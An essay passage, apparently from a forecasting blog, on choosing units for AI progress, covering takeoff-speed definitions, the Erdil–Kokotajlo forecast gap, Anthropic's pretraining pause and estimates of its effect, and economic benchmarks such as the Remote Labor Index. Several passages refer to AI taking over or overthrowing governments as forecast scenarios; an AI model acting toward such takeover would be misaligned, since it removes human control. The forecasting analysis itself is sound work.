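The threshold has drawn the most criticism. Christiano treated output as a sign of other large effects, including military advantage. Kokotajlo's 2020 post *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI might take over before economic growth speeds up at all. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* adds that governments may keep very strong AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, so the technology could advance a long way without making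 everyone rich. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says the definition would probably work if the measure of output could include the value of what AIs built for themselves after wiping out humanity.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* avoids some of this by measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate all of them. The time between two milestones stays the same under any order-preserving change of scale. Davidson's best guess is that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving three- to tenfold, that increase would take between 2.4 and 3.4 years, or less if AI speeds up the research. The drawback is that nobody can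 look up what AI *could* automate, whereas statistical offices publish figures on output.

After the four steps, Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree about how technology turns into effects. Christiano argues that people will optimize AI for usefulness, whereas evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for it, so systems slightly worse than the best should be almost as useful. Yudkowsky replies that a small change in brain design opened whole new domains to humans at once, and that continuous progress in a technology doesn't guarantee continuous effects. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but could not sustain a chain reaction.

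Christiano's forecast has also changed. In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If such a system soon doubled world output in a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because no four-year doubling would have come first.

### One in five or better than even

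*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had planned it as a debate but found that they agreed more than expected. They differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

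These forecasts are in the same unit, and they concern whether AI will rank above the best people, which doesn't change when the axis is stretched. Patel reports that both forecasters considered the gap fairly small, since either probability is high enough to make a plan necessary. The gap isn't small for a bettor, because 20 percent means odds of one to four and 50 percent means even odds.

Erdil traces the gap to the software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion, which might bring ten years of progress in six months. That figure depends on the choice of reference pace, since it means 20 times that pace, and the pace of recent years has not been constant. The underlying question, how many orders of magnitude the feedback loop would run before it fizzled out, is factual. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that it would run for many. Kokotajlo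 expects full automation of AI research, probably in 2027, and a large acceleration afterward.

Not all of their predictions for 2027 will help settle this. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so he would presumably agree about the games. Full automation of AI research is a better test. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 55 percent chance of happening in 2027 and Erdil would give it 10 percent. If it doesn't happen that year, the result favors Erdil's view by two to one, and if it does, the result favors Kokotajlo's by 5.5 to one.

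Erdil's forecasts appear to have moved. A 2025 interview with Patel has a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which points to the mid-2050s. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. AGI and full automation may be different thresholds, so the shift could be smaller than 15 years.

The shared threshold, "more competent than any human expert," is also vague about how many fields a system must surpass experts in. A system might surpass every mathematician and still be worse than a good laboratory manager at running a laboratory. With a clearer threshold, the two would mostly be left disagreeing about how much research a limited supply of chips can support. They also disagree about how well AIs would treat people whom they greatly outnumber and outthink, and no unit of progress is relevant to that question.

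### Six weeks or three days

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Dario Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

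Both numbers are in days, but they measure different things. Amodei compares the pause with one company's lead over another, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Lifland finds that every 14 to 21 days of pause delays the arrival of dangerous AI by about one day. Anthropic could therefore give up much of a lead without delaying dangerous AI by much.

The ratio is so low partly because research continues during the pause. If algorithms improve threefold to tenfold a year, six weeks of work makes the postponed run 13 to 30 percent more efficient. The company can also use its chips for other purposes in the meantime.

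The same model gives much larger effects for a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI model to improve the next one. Amodei says that Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A waiting period applies to each new model, so it slows the loop in which models help to build their successors.

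The length of a delay to a milestone doesn't depend on the scale used to measure progress, but "dangerous capabilities" is a less precise milestone than the other two, which have definitions. The estimate is also hard to test, because nobody will observe when the milestone would have arrived without the pause. The closest thing to a bet is about Anthropic's next model. At the recent pace of the company's capability index, the model would be 3.3 points below the trend if the delay carried through in full, and 0.2 points below if the delay were three days. If the model's date is uncertain by a month, that would hide most of the difference.

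A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also raised a factual doubt on the other side, wondering whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. If so, the pause caused a delay of less than six weeks, even in calendar time.

The larger dispute is over policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Someone could accept both figures for the delay and still agree with either Amodei or Lifland about policy.

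### Money and paid work

Economic measures seem to avoid these problems. People can worry about a doubling of unemployment without the long explanation that an index value of 300 needs. METR notes that time is a natural measure of human effort, but that money is more natural for measuring people and agents on the same scale.

The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring paid work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced it by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable's lead of about 20 percentage points is nearly as large as the other two models' scores. Comparing the models in percentage points makes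 sense for a client with a queue of such projects, because an additional 20 completed projects out of every hundred are worth as much as the first 20.

It is a weaker measure of the value of the work, because the index counts projects without weighting them by price. If ninety projects pay $100 each and ten pay $5,000 each, an agent that completes only the small ones finishes 90 percent of the projects but earns about 15 percent of the money. The index also cannot exceed 100 percent, and it covers freelance projects, which a client can describe and hand over. It leaves out jobs that depend on colleagues and shifting goals.

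The success rate also leaves out cost. METR describes a measure from Erol and colleagues that divides the cost of one attempt by the chance of success. An agent that costs $20 an attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time costs $50 per success. If it succeeds 1 percent of the time, each success costs $2,000, and a client would do better to hire a professional for $500. The calculation works only if the client can cheaply check which attempts succeeded.

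AI revenue is easier to observe but harder to interpret. It has been growing about 4.1-fold a year at the leading companies, while the cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If prices follow costs, the amount of AI service sold, at constant quality, is growing roughly 53-fold a year. Two forecasters using the same accounts could therefore report different growth rates for AI output, one fourfold and the other fiftyfold. Revenue also leaves out the value customers get beyond what they pay, which competition tends to increase while reducing revenue.

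World output has the same fault on a larger scale. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that AI can make and $50 on everything else. The AI goods then become 10,000 times cheaper, and people keep spending $50 on each group. At the old prices, they now consume about 5,000 times as much. At the new prices, they consume about twice as much, because the old basket would still cost just over $50. The geometric mean of the two, which American statisticians use, is a hundredfold rise. Whether output has doubled in a year can therefore depend on which measure somebody chooses, and a further thousandfold fall in the price of the AI goods would hardly change the figure at new prices.

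Output statistics also lag behind AI's abilities, because adoption depends on many other things. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help when something other than design is delaying vaccines. Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI, as Kokotajlo quotes it, is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. Under this condition, slow adoption doesn't affect whether software qualifies, but no published growth rate can show that the threshold has been passed.

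Time horizons can be only loosely connected to AI's practical effects. In METR's trials with software engineers, the measured effect of AI on their speed went from roughly a 20 percent slowdown to, with many caveats, a 20 percent gain, while the longest time horizons rose from about one hour to five. Conversely, many programmers stopped writing code by hand around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, but the time-horizon chart shows nothing unusual at that point.

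Money is therefore a good unit for measuring what AI has been worth to its buyers, and a company deciding whether to replace a contractor should use it. It gives poor early warning, though, because a government tracking cyberattacks this way would see the danger only after attacks had caused losses.

### Whether ability has a true scale

The critic who compared one upgrade of Claude Opus with all earlier progress doubts that AI capability has a good scale. On this view, people can roughly tell more capability from less, as they can with musicianship or the happiness of a childhood, but each index spaces the differences differently. The evidence so far favors the critic, since popular measures of the same models differ even in the shape of their trends.

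Even without an agreed unit, people can compare some gaps between models as well as rank them. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 contains the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it is larger on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. When gaps don't overlap, people can often still agree which is larger if the difference is extreme. Few would say the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was bigger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

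The history of temperature measurement gives some hope that disputes about units can be resolved. Early thermometers used the expansion of a liquid and divided the range between two fixed points into equal parts. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the fixed points disagreed slightly in between, and neither worked at all temperatures, since mercury freezes at −39°C and alcohol boils at 78°C. Physicists couldn't find out which liquid expanded evenly without already having a true temperature scale. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* describes how they solved this problem by improving instruments and theory in turn.

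Lord Kelvin's solution in the mid-nineteenth century was to define temperature by what heat engines can do. An ideal engine running between two temperatures can turn at most a fraction

1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot

of the heat it takes in into work, whatever substance it uses. Between objects at 60°C and 30°C, the limit is 9 percent, and this fixes the ratio of their temperatures at 333 to 303. No thermometer liquid comes into it.

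An AI scale comparable to temperature would need a law in which one number predicts many different results, whichever tests the number came from. The scaling laws that link compute to loss are the best candidates, but loss is only loosely related to useful ability. The analogy has other weak points. Thermometer liquids all expand almost evenly, while one AI index rises linearly and another exponentially. Freezing and boiling water gave temperature fixed points that didn't depend on the thermometer, whereas test-makers choose benchmarks to suit current models. On the other hand, AI is easier to experiment on than people are, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times, reset it, and remove parts of it.

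A true scale of AI progress may come, but more than a century passed between Fahrenheit's thermometer and Kelvin's definition of absolute temperature, and few AI forecasts extend that far. Until then, the most workable approach is to choose the unit that suits the decision being made. METR formalizes this by assigning a value to each combination of score and cost, then rating an agent at the spending level that is best for the buyer.

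Suppose one agent scores 60 for $10 and another scores 90 for $1,000. A buyer who values each point at $10 gains $590 from the first and loses $100 on the second. A buyer who values each point at $50 gains $2,990 from the first and $3,500 from the second. Once cost matters, the ranking of the agents depends on the buyer, so there is no single order for a scale to preserve.

A weakness of this position is that forecasters write for many readers and can pick whichever decision makes their chart look dramatic. Publishing the raw scores and costs beside the chosen unit lets readers facing other decisions redo the conversion. This helps least with dangerous abilities, where the decision is clear but nobody yet knows which score indicates danger.
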